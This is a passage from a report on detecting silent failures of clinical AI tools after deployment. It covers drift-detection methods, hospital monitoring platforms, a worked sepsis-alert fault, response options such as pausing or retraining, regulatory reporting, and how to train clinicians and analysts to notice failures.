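The researchers also created artificial changes by adding more patients of one kind. With 4,000 images in each group, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. The test detected a 40% increase in men with 4,000 images, but no increase at all with 500. A small hospital may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

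Tests of this kind can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, D3M, intended to do so. In D3M, the model's last layer can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions. These versions mostly agree on familiar patients, but tend to disagree more on patients for whom the training data gave little guidance.

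Suppose the hospital uses batches of 20 patients. Before launch, it takes many batches of familiar patients. For each batch, it finds the version that disagrees most with the main prediction and counts the patients on whom they differ. In 90% of the batches, the count is three or fewer. After launch, the count for a new batch is six, so D3M raises an alarm. D3M doesn't raise an alarm if the new patients are different but the versions still agree about them.

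The researchers tested D3M on two medical models, one that predicted heart disease and one that looked for cancer in images of lymph nodes. They gave D3M batches of data from hospitals where they knew the model did worse. They compared it with several other methods, including Detectron, an earlier method also based on disagreement. The table shows how often each method detected the problem.

| | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
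|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Heart disease, Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Lymph nodes, D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Lymph nodes, Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

D3M worked well on the images and less well on heart disease, where its results varied widely between runs. A test that checked only for a change in the data detected 98% of the heart disease problems using 50 cases, more than either disagreement method. But every change in this part of the study was harmful, so raising an alarm at any change was always correct.

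D3M should have an advantage over other methods when a change is harmless. The researchers trained a model on hospital patients from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly dropped, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more older patients. All the methods detected the clear drop in performance. This second test was easy, since few hospitals would use a model for elderly patients if it had been trained only on younger ones.

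A hospital probably can't add D3M to a commercial product on its own, because the method requires the model to have a particular kind of final layer. But Nguyen and colleagues show that D3M can run after launch without the original training data, which would make it easier for a vendor to include.

All label-free methods can miss concept drift. For example, when dexamethasone improved survival from COVID-19, the inputs did not change, so predictions from alternative versions of a model would have differed no more than before.

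### Formal tests and harmless changes

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal statistical tests. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after launch. With a formal test, a hospital knows in advance how often the test will raise a false alarm and how likely it is to detect a problem of a given size. Two analysts with the same data should therefore reach the same conclusion, which helps when the hospital has to justify its decision to a regulator. Without an agreed rule, one analyst may dismiss a 5% shift in an input while another may want to act immediately.

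The main objection to formal tests is that they can overwhelm the team with changes that don't matter. With enough data, almost any difference is statistically significant. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues) describes a model at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota that makes about 80,000 predictions a day from 126 inputs. If staff tested each input at the 5% level, chance alone would make about six appear to have changed, and many of the real changes would be in inputs that hardly influence the score.

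Dolin and colleagues use two separate tests. The first checks whether the data have changed. If they have, the second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin the hospital set in advance, beyond which a fall would matter clinically. Harmless changes in the data can trigger the first test but should rarely trigger the second.

Allowing a margin increases the number of patients needed, though. Suppose the hospital tolerates a fall in sensitivity of up to five points, from 85% to 80%, and sensitivity has really dropped to 75%. Showing that the fall exceeds the margin takes about 420 patients with the condition, compared with 91 to show any fall. At a prevalence of 3.3%, finding 420 such patients takes about 12,700 encounters. A hospital with few cases would have to choose between waiting longer and acting on weaker evidence.

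The proposal is a position paper without experiments and does not cover tools that write text, but it makes a strong case for agreeing on error rates and margins in advance. The objection is most convincing against sending every significant change in the inputs to the governance team. Hospitals can avoid that by using input tests to decide when to pay for labels, as Kore and colleagues also suggest. If the inputs changed, an analyst would check a sample of diagnoses before anyone warned the clinicians.

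Statistical significance can also distract from the size of a change. Faust and colleagues found that the Mayo model's average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day. The trend was highly significant, but they considered it small in practice. If they meant percentage points, however, the rise would add up to nearly four points over two years, which could matter for a score that is close to zero for most patients.

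### Two monitoring platforms

The Mayo Clinic's Control Tower model estimates which patients in two hospitals may need palliative care. The clinic's data science team built a platform to monitor the model and, by July 2023, had used it for two years. Four team members took monthly turns checking the platform every Monday and Thursday.

The platform shows the number of predictions each day. A day with none probably means that a data feed has broken. The platform also shows the spread of scores over the past two weeks, and the values and missing data for every input. It compares recent scores and inputs with the training data, and ranks the inputs by their influence on the model so that staff can investigate the important ones first.

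These checks found a fault that clinicians rarely notice. The team saw a gradual fall in the number of results the model received for troponin, a blood test for heart damage. The laboratory had started to use a new code that was not in the training data, so results with that code did not reach the model. The team linked the new code to the old input and did not need to retrain the model. Automatic retraining could have made things worse, because the model might have learned to treat missing troponin results as meaningful.

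Most of the other errors came from problems in the technical systems around the model, such as slow databases, expired certificates and an upgrade to the patient-record software. The team had planned to collect data on which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority, so the platform could not measure accuracy. Faust and colleagues report that the predictions were mostly stable, which doesn't show that they were still correct.

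FAMOS, the system that Luis and colleagues tested, monitors products from several vendors. Each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary figures, so patient data stay on site. The study used 898 X-rays from one hospital trust and 564 from another. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

FAMOS flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual, and most of them had quality problems, such as poor positioning. However, the cut-off for flagging was close to the 90th percentile of the same images, so the system would have flagged nearly one in ten whatever their quality. The number of flags is therefore weak evidence of whether the images had changed.

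The system also tracked how often human readers accepted the AI's findings over ten sessions. The rate stayed near 72% at one trust and rose from about 70% to about 83% at the other. The rise could reflect automation bias, or the readers may have learned when to trust the AI. Nobody had established the correct answers, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. No individual reader's results crossed the alarm limit.

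The platform deleted the second trust's data on inputs and AI outputs after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. A hospital investigating a fault that began two months earlier would also be missing the data from when it started. The researchers recommend longer storage. Some of them work for the company that makes the platform. The study did not test the platform on a known fault, so it shows that the platform can run in two hospital trusts but not how reliably it would detect a failing model.

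### Who receives the alarm

A dashboard helps little if nobody is responsible for checking it. At Mayo, the person on duty emailed the rest of the team about any shift in the figures, and they decided together whether to act. IHI describes organisations that assign each model to three people: a clinician who knows how staff use it, a data scientist who can interpret the figures, and an IT specialist who manages the systems it runs on. One of the three still has to be the first contact, or each may assume another has dealt with the alarm.

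The people who use the model also need to hear about problems. Mayo's team sent clinicians colour-coded notices. Blue meant that everything was working, and green meant a small change to the screen. Yellow meant that performance might be worse, for example because the scores were a day old, and clinicians decided how much to rely on the scores. Red meant a serious fault, such as a completely missing input, and staff had to stop using the tool until the team had fixed it.

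## From a warning signal to a decision

An alarm shows that a figure has changed. Someone then has to find out why and decide what to do. For example, a hypothetical group of two equally large hospitals uses a sepsis score that previously triggered 40 alerts per 1,000 encounters, 6 of them for patients with sepsis, giving a PPV of 15%. Over the past four weeks, it has triggered 70 alerts per 1,000 encounters, but still only 6 are correct, so PPV has fallen to about 9%.

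If more sepsis had caused the extra alerts, correct alerts should have risen too. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis before the change, and the model flagged 6 of them and 34 of the other 990. If it kept flagging both groups at the same rates, sepsis would have to become six times as common to produce 70 alerts per 1,000 patients, and more than half of those alerts would be correct.

| Per 1,000 encounters | Before | Now | If only sepsis had increased |
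|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Correct alerts | 6 | 6 | 38 |
| False alerts | 34 | 64 | 32 |
| PPV | 15% | 9% | 54% |

All 30 extra alerts went to patients without sepsis, so something is raising their scores above the threshold. A laboratory may be sending values in a different unit, or an update may have changed the software. The hospitals may also be admitting different patients, such as people with influenza, who often have a fever but rarely have sepsis.

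### Finding the cause

The analyst first checks the figures. If the dashboard has started counting repeat alerts for the same patient, the rise may not be real. The analyst also has to allow for diagnoses that haven't arrived yet. In this case, a direct count in the record system also gives 70.

The next things to check are the data feed, the software versions and the volumes. A plot of daily alerts shows a jump on 3 March, which suggests a technical change, since the mix of patients usually changes more gradually. The model version, the threshold and the number of encounters are unchanged, but the average lactate result is several times higher than in the silent trial.

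The analyst then splits the figures by site, machine and patient group. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital, on one generation of equipment or in one group of patients. Here, Hospital A still has 40 alerts per 1,000 encounters, while Hospital B has 100. Hospital B's laboratory installed a new analyser on 3 March.

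A clinician reads the records of 20 randomly chosen false alerts from Hospital B. In 13 of them, the patient's lactate was normal, but the new analyser reports lactate in milligrams per decilitre and the model expects millimoles per litre. A healthy result of 1 therefore reaches the model as 9, a level typical of critically ill patients. Most of the septic patients who triggered alerts already had high scores, so the number of correct alerts hardly changed. The clinician should also read some records of patients without an alert, in case the model is missing more patients with sepsis.

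The analyst converts the lactate values and reruns the model on the stored data. If alerts at Hospital B drop back to 40, the lactate unit was the cause. If they stay near 100, the analyst can compare similar patients before and after the change, for example those over 70 with pneumonia. If the alert rate within each group has not changed, the hospital is seeing more patients from the groups that trigger alerts.

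The same rerun helps staff identify patients who may have been harmed. Hospital B has had 2,000 encounters since 3 March, so about 120 patients had an alert they would not otherwise have had, and staff can check which of them received unnecessary antibiotics. A rerun cannot identify septic patients whose correct alerts staff ignored among so many false ones. To find them, someone has to read the septic patients' records and check whether treatment started later than before. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the version, the relevant inputs and outputs, and the clinician's interpretation when the output materially affects care, so that staff can reconstruct such cases.

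### Choosing a response

Clinicians at Hospital B should hear about the problem on the first day, before anyone knows the cause. The governance team then has several options. The column on who agrees gives a sensible division of authority, not a legal rule.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback | Who agrees | Care in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Ranking is good, but alerts are too many or too few | Fewer false alerts mean more missed patients, and the reverse | Clinicians who act on the alerts; governance team | Tool stays on |
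| Recalibrate | Risks are consistently too high or too low | Makes things worse if treatment or missing labels caused the gap | Governance team; developer | Tool stays on with a warning |
| Retrain | Inputs now relate to the outcome differently | Needs many reliable labels and a new validation | Developer; governance team; regulator, if the change needs approval | Old version, restricted or off |
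| Restrict | The fault affects one site, machine or group | Staff must know whom the tool no longer covers | Clinical leads there; governance team | Usual checks for excluded patients |
| Pause | Serious harm is possible and the cause is unknown | Patients lose the correct alerts | One person on call, then governance team | Previous screening rule or extra human checks |
| Withdraw | Nobody can fix the tool, or it doesn't help even when it works | Staff need a permanent alternative | Governance team; hospital leadership | Permanent alternative |

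If an update caused the problem, the hospital may also be able to return to the previous version, provided the supplier still supports it.

In the invented case, the best response is to correct the unit conversion and switch off the alerts at Hospital B until that is done. Raising the threshold across the group would also reduce the alerts, but Hospital A, where nothing was wrong, would then miss septic patients. Retraining would be worse, because the model would learn from lactate values on two scales.

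Moving the threshold is quick, and hospitals can often do it themselves. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic as saying that each health system has to balance missed patients against false alerts for each type of user. Larger changes need more evidence. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* mentions statistical procedures for choosing an updating method, from simple recalibration to full retraining. These procedures need consistently defined labels. If a hospital has just changed its definition of sepsis, combining old and new records would train the model on two definitions.

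*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied model updating in seven Toronto hospitals. According to *Managing Data Shifts in Clinical AI*, the study used the records of more than 143,000 patients and combined label-free detection of data shifts with methods for updating the model. A hospital that buys a locked product can't update the model and has to ask the developer to do it.

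### What a pause costs

A model with many false alerts may still be helping patients, so pausing it may not be the safe choice. A study of TREWS, another sepsis warning system, covered more than 590,000 encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

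If the invented group has 1,000 encounters a week, a four-week pause at both hospitals would remove 24 correct alerts and 256 false ones. Applying the TREWS difference to those 24 patients gives about 0.8 extra deaths. That is probably too high, because clinicians would recognise some of the patients anyway, and the patients whose alerts got a quick response may have differed from the others. Still, the governance team should weigh an estimate like this against the time staff spend on the 256 false alerts and the unnecessary treatment that some of them cause.

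When a hospital pauses a tool, staff have to know it is off, and what replaces it matters as much as how long the pause lasts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes sepsis alerts sent to emergency department nurses, who passed about 55% of them on to physicians. Those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time, which the researchers suggest may help explain the lower mortality they observed. A hospital that paused these alerts would also lose the conversations they prompt between nurses and physicians, unless it gave nurses another reason to start them.

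Someone must be able to pause the tool at night, when the governance team isn't meeting. Pausing it would lose the invented group less than one correct alert a day on average, so letting one person on call do this carries little risk. The decision to restart can wait until the whole team meets. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, urges buyers to decide who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

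### Michigan switches off its sepsis alert

Nurses at the University of Michigan noticed the problem first, reporting in the spring of 2020 that Epic's sepsis model was producing too many alerts. In the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who chaired the hospital's clinical AI committee, said the alert levels "felt untenable". The committee switched the alerts off in April, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Its explanation was that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

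*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later compared the same model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each of four health systems had its first COVID-19 case. Alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the number of hospital patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Part of that increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept healthier patients away. But this can't explain all of it, because the share would have risen only to 14% even if none of the 3,525 absent patients would have triggered an alert. More of the remaining patients must have crossed the threshold, either because they were sicker or because the model misclassified COVID-19 as sepsis. The study did not measure accuracy, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

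The committee therefore acted on the nurses' reports and a plausible explanation, without a published measurement of how many alerts were wrong. That seems defensible. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis, so the response may not suit COVID-19. The model was already weak, and in the Michigan validation published the following year it missed about two in three septic patients. The same decision would have needed more evidence if the model had been better.

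### Rules agreed in advance

Michigan's committee had to decide in the middle of an emergency. Hospitals could agree beforehand which results require which response, but they have little tested guidance on how to do so. Fosset and colleagues note that existing frameworks do not specify when a monitoring signal should lead to a formal re-evaluation.

Al-Horani and Tadesse propose a review when the AUC falls by more than 5% or the calibration slope changes by more than 20%. After the review, staff keep monitoring the model, recalibrate it or return to an earlier version. Under these rules, the sepsis score that Kopanitsa followed would not have needed a review in its first six months, when the slope fell by 13%. It would have needed one after that, when the slope had fallen by 30% and the AUC by 6%.

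They also use the population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of a variable has moved. An index above 0.1 calls for an investigation and one above 0.2 for retraining. This rule could miss the invented case. If the analyst sorts patients only into flagged and unflagged, the shares change from 4% and 96% to 7% and 93%, and the index is:

(0.07 − 0.04) × ln(0.07/0.04) + (0.93 − 0.96) × ln(0.93/0.96) ≈ 0.018

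Alerts have risen by 75%, yet the index is less than a fifth of the level that would trigger an investigation, because most patients still have no alert. Sorting the scores into more bands would give a higher figure, though not necessarily one above 0.1. The thresholds are proposals, which Al-Horani and Tadesse say hospitals must adapt to their own patients and tolerance for risk.

### AEGIS

Afdideh and colleagues, most of them at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, have turned rules of this kind into a working system called AEGIS, which they described in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. It is meant for models that a manufacturer retrains as new data arrive. At each round of retraining, AEGIS separately assesses whether the new version is fit for use and whether the version already in use is still safe.

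For the new version, AEGIS goes through four possible decisions in order and stops at the first that applies. The conditions below are the main ones in the sepsis test.

| Decision | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 | The new version stays out of use |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723 | People examine it before deciding |
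| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted | It goes into use with closer monitoring |
| Approve | It passes every check | It goes into use |

AEGIS separately issues an ALARM about the version in use if that version performs badly on the newest data or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. A new version can therefore be approved while the current one triggers an ALARM. The worst combination is an ALARM and a rejected new version, because the model in use may be unsafe and no replacement is ready.

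The sepsis test used public records of 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital, with 4,067 set aside as a fixed test set. AEGIS approved the first version and five updates trained on ordinary data. The researchers then deliberately introduced problems. Data from a second hospital led to conditional approval, and a small loss of sensitivity led to clinical review. A batch of 100 patients with severely distorted values set off an ALARM about the old version, and 25,000 corrupted records led to a rejection with an ALARM. A simpler rule using only the 0.65 limit would have caught only the problem with the 25,000 corrupted records.

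Because the researchers designed each problem to produce a particular decision, the test shows that the software follows its rules but doesn't show whether those rules are good. One result is questionable, because AEGIS sent version 7 for review but approved version 8, which had a slightly lower sensitivity (0.697, compared with 0.702). The ALARM had suspended version 8's comparison with the first version, on the reasoning that a replacement is more urgent when the model in use is at risk. But distorted input data had caused the ALARM. In a hospital, the distortion could come from a fault like the one with the lactate unit, which a new version of the model would not fix.

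The researchers also checked whether AEGIS could detect a real difference between two hospitals. They drew 100 batches of each size from both. At the 30% limit, AEGIS raised no false alarms for batches from the original hospital. It flagged none of the second hospital's batches of 100 patients, 11% of its batches of 200, and all of its batches of 500. A small hospital might therefore wait a long time for a warning. Because this check uses only inputs, it also can't detect concept drift.

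A second test used a program that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. Its data included scans from before surgery and after treatment, so the differences between scans were real. AEGIS could only approve or reject each new version, which had to score at least as well as the last approved one. The score measured overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect. AEGIS approved version 7, which scored 0.742. It rejected version 8, which scored 0.723, and the next four versions.

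That outcome depended on a very small margin. If AEGIS had allowed a drop slightly larger than 0.019, it would have approved version 8 and then used it as the standard for version 9. All five versions would have passed while the score gradually fell to 0.698. A fixed standard, like the one in the sepsis test, guards against this. The researchers describe all their thresholds as illustrative, and they have not tried AEGIS in live care.

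### Reporting outside the hospital

A hospital should usually tell the supplier first, because other hospitals may have the same fault. In the lactate case, a useful report would give the model version, the date of the change, the type of analyser, the alert counts before and after, and a few anonymised examples. The supplier could then warn every customer with that analyser. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues) also recommends that hospitals work with developers on a checklist and ongoing monitoring.

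A hospital that finds a failure may need to report it to a regulator as well as the supplier. In the US, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events involving medical devices to the FDA, as Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 days, or 5 if they need to act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation is the main law on reporting such incidents, and the AI Act adds to it.

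The lactate fault might count as a malfunction, since it has a date, a cause and a list of affected patients. A slow fall in sensitivity fits the system badly, because nobody can say which patients were missed because of it.

Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's database for 2010 to 2023 and found 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Most reports describe faults that a device without AI could also have, such as a wrong glucose reading. Two reports record a death, but according to the descriptions, the device was not to blame in either case.

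The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. None gives the location of the event, 32% have no date, and 73% omit whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Without a location or date, nobody can link a report to a new scanner or a software upgrade.

These figures can't show how many failures go unrecorded. The database doesn't record how often hospitals use each device, and a company with many reports may just be more careful about reporting. The database also has no category for a gradual loss of accuracy, so a low count is not evidence that such losses are rare. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the protocol for a review covering three jurisdictions, also raises the concern that many events remain hidden.

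Babic and colleagues recommend that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on drift and stability, which would not depend on anyone identifying an injured patient. ECRI is working with the FDA on a different approach and, according to Health Data Management, is looking for US hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use.

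## What clinicians and governance staff need to learn, and whether training works

Detecting a silent failure takes several people, who don't all need the same knowledge. A nurse who answers sepsis alerts doesn't need to read a CUSUM chart, and an analyst who can read one may not realise that a lactate of 9 is implausible in a healthy-looking patient. The table lists the skills each person's task requires.

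| Role | Task | Skills | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside clinician | Use each output safely and report suspicions | Know which patients the tool is for; read a PPV; judge the case before looking at the output; know whom to tell | If PPV is 15%, how many of 20 flagged patients have sepsis? (About 3) |
| Clinical lead | Review cases where clinician and tool disagreed | Decide from the record who was right; notice what the errors have in common | Review the same 20 cases as a colleague and compare answers |
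| Analyst | Detect a change and find its cause | Read control charts; allow for late diagnoses; split results by site, machine and patient group | Find a fault that a colleague has hidden in old data |
| IT or equipment specialist | Keep the inputs reliable | Know which models depend on which codes and machines; warn the analyst before a change | Name the models that a new lactate code would affect |
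| Committee member | Decide whether to continue, restrict or pause | Estimate the harm from each choice; know what an AUC leaves out | Estimate how many correct alerts a four-week pause would lose |

A clinician who knows the PPV can tell when a run of false alerts is suspicious. If 15% of alerts are normally correct, a nurse who gets ten false alerts in a row has seen nothing unusual, since this happens about one time in five. Thirty in a row would happen less than one time in 100, and she should report it.

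Clinicians who judge a case before seeing the AI's output have something to compare it with. A radiologist can record a reading before switching on the AI's marks. A GP can jot down the three most important facts from a visit before opening the AI scribe's draft, and if "weight loss" is on her list but not in the note, she will see the omission. This is harder for a nurse interrupted by an alert, because she sees the tool's output before she has formed her own judgment.

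A clinical lead who reviews only disagreements between the tool and the clinician will miss the cases that both got wrong. If a tool misses ten septic patients and the clinicians miss four of the same ten, the disagreements include at most six of the ten. The lead therefore also needs to review a random sample of cases where the tool and the clinician agreed.

Committee members have to weigh the harms of pausing a model against the harms of keeping it running. Someone who considers only the false alerts a pause would remove, and not the correct alerts it would also remove, will always vote to pause.

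### What the published frameworks ask for

Russell, Novak and colleagues (2023), in *Competencies for the Use of Artificial Intelligence–Based Tools by Health Care Professionals*, interviewed 15 US experts in early 2021. Nine came from medicine, two from nursing and one from pharmacy, and the other three were non-clinical scholars. The researchers drafted a list from the interviews, sent it to the experts for comment and agreed on six domains with 25 competencies. They acknowledge interviewing no hospital administrators.

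Only one of the 25 competencies covers monitoring a tool in use. Under it, clinicians should help with ongoing monitoring and pass on feedback through "established organizational channels", which requires the hospital to have such channels. Most of the others concern understanding a tool, judging whether it suits a patient and explaining its output. The experts also said that hospitals need a new group of professionals with advanced training to oversee AI, but the list doesn't include what those professionals should learn.

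Health Education England, the NHS training body that later merged into NHS England, developed its framework with the University of Manchester through workshops and a survey. Health Education England says those involved included academics, students, clinicians and IT professionals. The framework divides staff into five types. Shapers set national policy, Drivers lead adoption locally, Creators build the tools, Embedders deploy and evaluate them, and Users work with them.

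Health Education England's *6.0 Artificial Intelligence* makes Drivers and Embedders responsible for identifying "model decay". It says Users should keep a "critical eye" and maintain their own clinical skills. The next table compares the two frameworks on the skills needed to detect a failure.

| Skill | Russell and colleagues | Health Education England |
|---|---|---|
| Check how developers validated the tool, and on whom | All clinicians | Drivers and Embedders |
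| Read a PPV | All clinicians, as part of a tool's "statistical properties" | Creators and Embedders |
| Keep one's own judgement | All clinicians | Users |
| Pass on problems | All clinicians | Creators, Embedders and Users |
| Find a decline after launch | All clinicians help with monitoring | Drivers and Embedders |
| Decide what to do about it | No specific competency | Drivers correct adverse effects; Drivers and Embedders arrange a back-up |

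The English framework is the better guide to detecting failure because it assigns the work to particular people. But it lists "precision", another name for PPV, only for Creators and Embedders. A nurse could meet every statement for Users without knowing that 85 of 100 sepsis alerts are normally false. Under the framework, Users should also know what to do when a system "fails or is inaccessible", which helps only if they can tell it has failed. Health Education England's *4.0 Human factors*, the part that covers management, dates from February 2023 and was due for review a year later.

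Newer proposals are aimed at medical education. *AI in the Health Sector* derives a list from published research and presents it as a first proposal that educators may need to change once they see how students perform. *A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* argues that general guidance, such as UNESCO's framework for AI literacy, doesn't meet the needs of clinical practice, and that responsible use depends partly on clinicians' ability to oversee AI. By May 2026, Hunt, Sprehe and colleagues (2026) had published a review of such lists, *What the AI era doctor should know*.

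Medical schools also have to find time for this training. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence in Health Professions Education* (2023), Bonnie Miller of Vanderbilt University, one of Russell's co-authors, suggested that entry requirements could emphasise statistics over calculus. That would help with detection, since a doctor who understands chance variation can quickly learn to read a control chart.

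Russell and colleagues leave the choice of teaching method to educators. Fifteen experts agreed on what clinicians should know, but a trial is needed to show whether clinicians who know it catch more failures.

### Trained physicians and wrong advice

The most relevant trial so far is the one with 44 AI-trained physicians mentioned earlier, which ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Qazi and colleagues report it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of them, chosen at random, got its normal suggestions. For the other half, the researchers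 had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

| | Normal advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because both groups got good advice on three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points lower than the other group. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

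The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a course in critical evaluation. To find out whether the course helped, researchers would have to randomise who takes it, as well as randomising the errors. If trained physicians' scores dropped by 14 points after wrong advice, the course would have prevented nearly half of the loss if untrained physicians' scores dropped by 25, but none of it if theirs also dropped by 14.

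The trial also measured how well physicians reasoned, not whether they noticed that the tool was failing. A physician who rejected a wrong suggestion and told nobody would get full marks, but in a hospital the same error would reach the next doctor. Half of the cases contained errors, so a physician who caught the first had good reason to check the rest. Physicians would have much less warning with a tool that is wrong once in 50 cases.

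A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, examined the benefits of access to a language model among 58 physicians, also in Pakistan, who had all received AI training. Those with access scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, and took about the same time per case. The paper concludes that AI education is critical, but because every participant had been trained, the trial did not test the effect of training.

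A comparison with the trial by Goh and colleagues does not show that the training made the difference. Physicians in that trial were not required to take a course and gained almost nothing from GPT-4, but they scored 74% without it, which left them much less room to improve than a group that started at 43%.

The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it. Trained physicians did not get the full benefit of good advice in this trial, and bad advice misled them in the other. A course that taught them only to be more suspicious might reduce the harm from bad advice, but they would probably benefit even less from good advice.

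### Teaching one tool at a time

General courses can't teach a nurse what to expect from a particular alert. For a sepsis score, she could learn the essentials from one page listing the intended patients, the local PPV, the usual number of alerts per shift, the known blind spots and whom to call. For version 2 of Epic's model, the blind spots would include the first hour of a stay.

Miller describes a similar idea, a "model facts" label like the nutrition label on food. It might describe the model's training data and the question the model answers, and give its sensitivity and specificity. A vendor's label would need local figures alongside it.

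The best time to teach this is probably when a hospital introduces the tool. Alison Whelan of the Association of American Medical Colleges told the same workshop that she used to teach students about whole-genome sequencing before doctors could use it. The students learned it, but it soon became irrelevant to them. When a new genetic test came into use, everyone wanted to know how it worked. By the same reasoning, a hospital should teach staff again when it changes the tool's threshold or installs a new version.

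There is little evidence on such instruction. Miller and her colleagues reviewed papers on putting AI tools into clinical use and found many that described the process but far fewer that discussed how clinicians had been trained. Instruction also can't cover a weakness that nobody knows about yet. In the invented lactate case, a page written before the laboratory changed its unit would not have mentioned units. It could still have helped if it gave the normal number of alerts, because staff would have seen that the new number was far too high.

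### Practising on planted errors

In a simulation with planted errors, the instructor makes some of a tool's output wrong, clinicians work through cases with it, and they then find out which errors they accepted. Qazi and colleagues planted errors to measure a weakness, but instructors could use the same cases to teach. Students are starting to do exercises with chatbots. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students had a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

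Anyone who evaluates such an exercise has to count both the errors people catch and the correct outputs they reject. Suppose a clinician reviews 20 outputs, 4 of which are wrong.

| | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exercise | 1 of 4 | 1 of 16 |
| After, if she has learned to tell them apart | 3 of 4 | 2 of 16 |
| After, if she has only become more suspicious | 3 of 4 | 9 of 16 |

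Even the good result could do more harm than good in practice, where errors are rarer. If 10 of 1,000 real outputs are wrong, a clinician rejecting outputs at the new rates would catch about 5 more errors but also reject about 62 more correct outputs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each mistake. An extra look at an X-ray takes a minute, but ignoring a correct sepsis alert could be fatal.

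The method may suit analysts better than clinicians, because realistic exercises for analysts are easy to build from old data. An instructor can take six months of records, convert the lactate values to another unit from a chosen date onward, and ask the analyst to find the date and the cause. Faulty codes, such as the one that kept troponin results from reaching the Mayo Clinic's model, would work equally well. The hospital can measure how long the analyst takes to find each fault and how many false alarms they raise.

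Finding planted faults in an exercise doesn't prove that an analyst will find real ones. Analysts in an exercise know there is probably something to find, whereas in routine work the dashboard has usually been normal for months. A hospital could test whether analysts notice faults they aren't expecting by planting one in a copy of the monitoring data without telling the person on duty, as long as the copy can't affect patients and someone else is watching the real figures.

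### Feedback on overrides and practice without AI

Clinicians seldom find out whether they were right to override an alert, so they have little to learn from. A hospital could send each doctor a monthly list of the alerts she overrode, with the final diagnoses. Individual cases would be more useful than rates, because a single doctor's rates vary too much by chance, and she can learn what she overlooked from as few as two cases.

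The Penda clinics in Nairobi gave clinicians feedback by showing them how they compared with colleagues. Fewer visits then ended with an unresolved red warning, but Penda also improved the tool in the same period, so the drop can't be attributed to the feedback alone.

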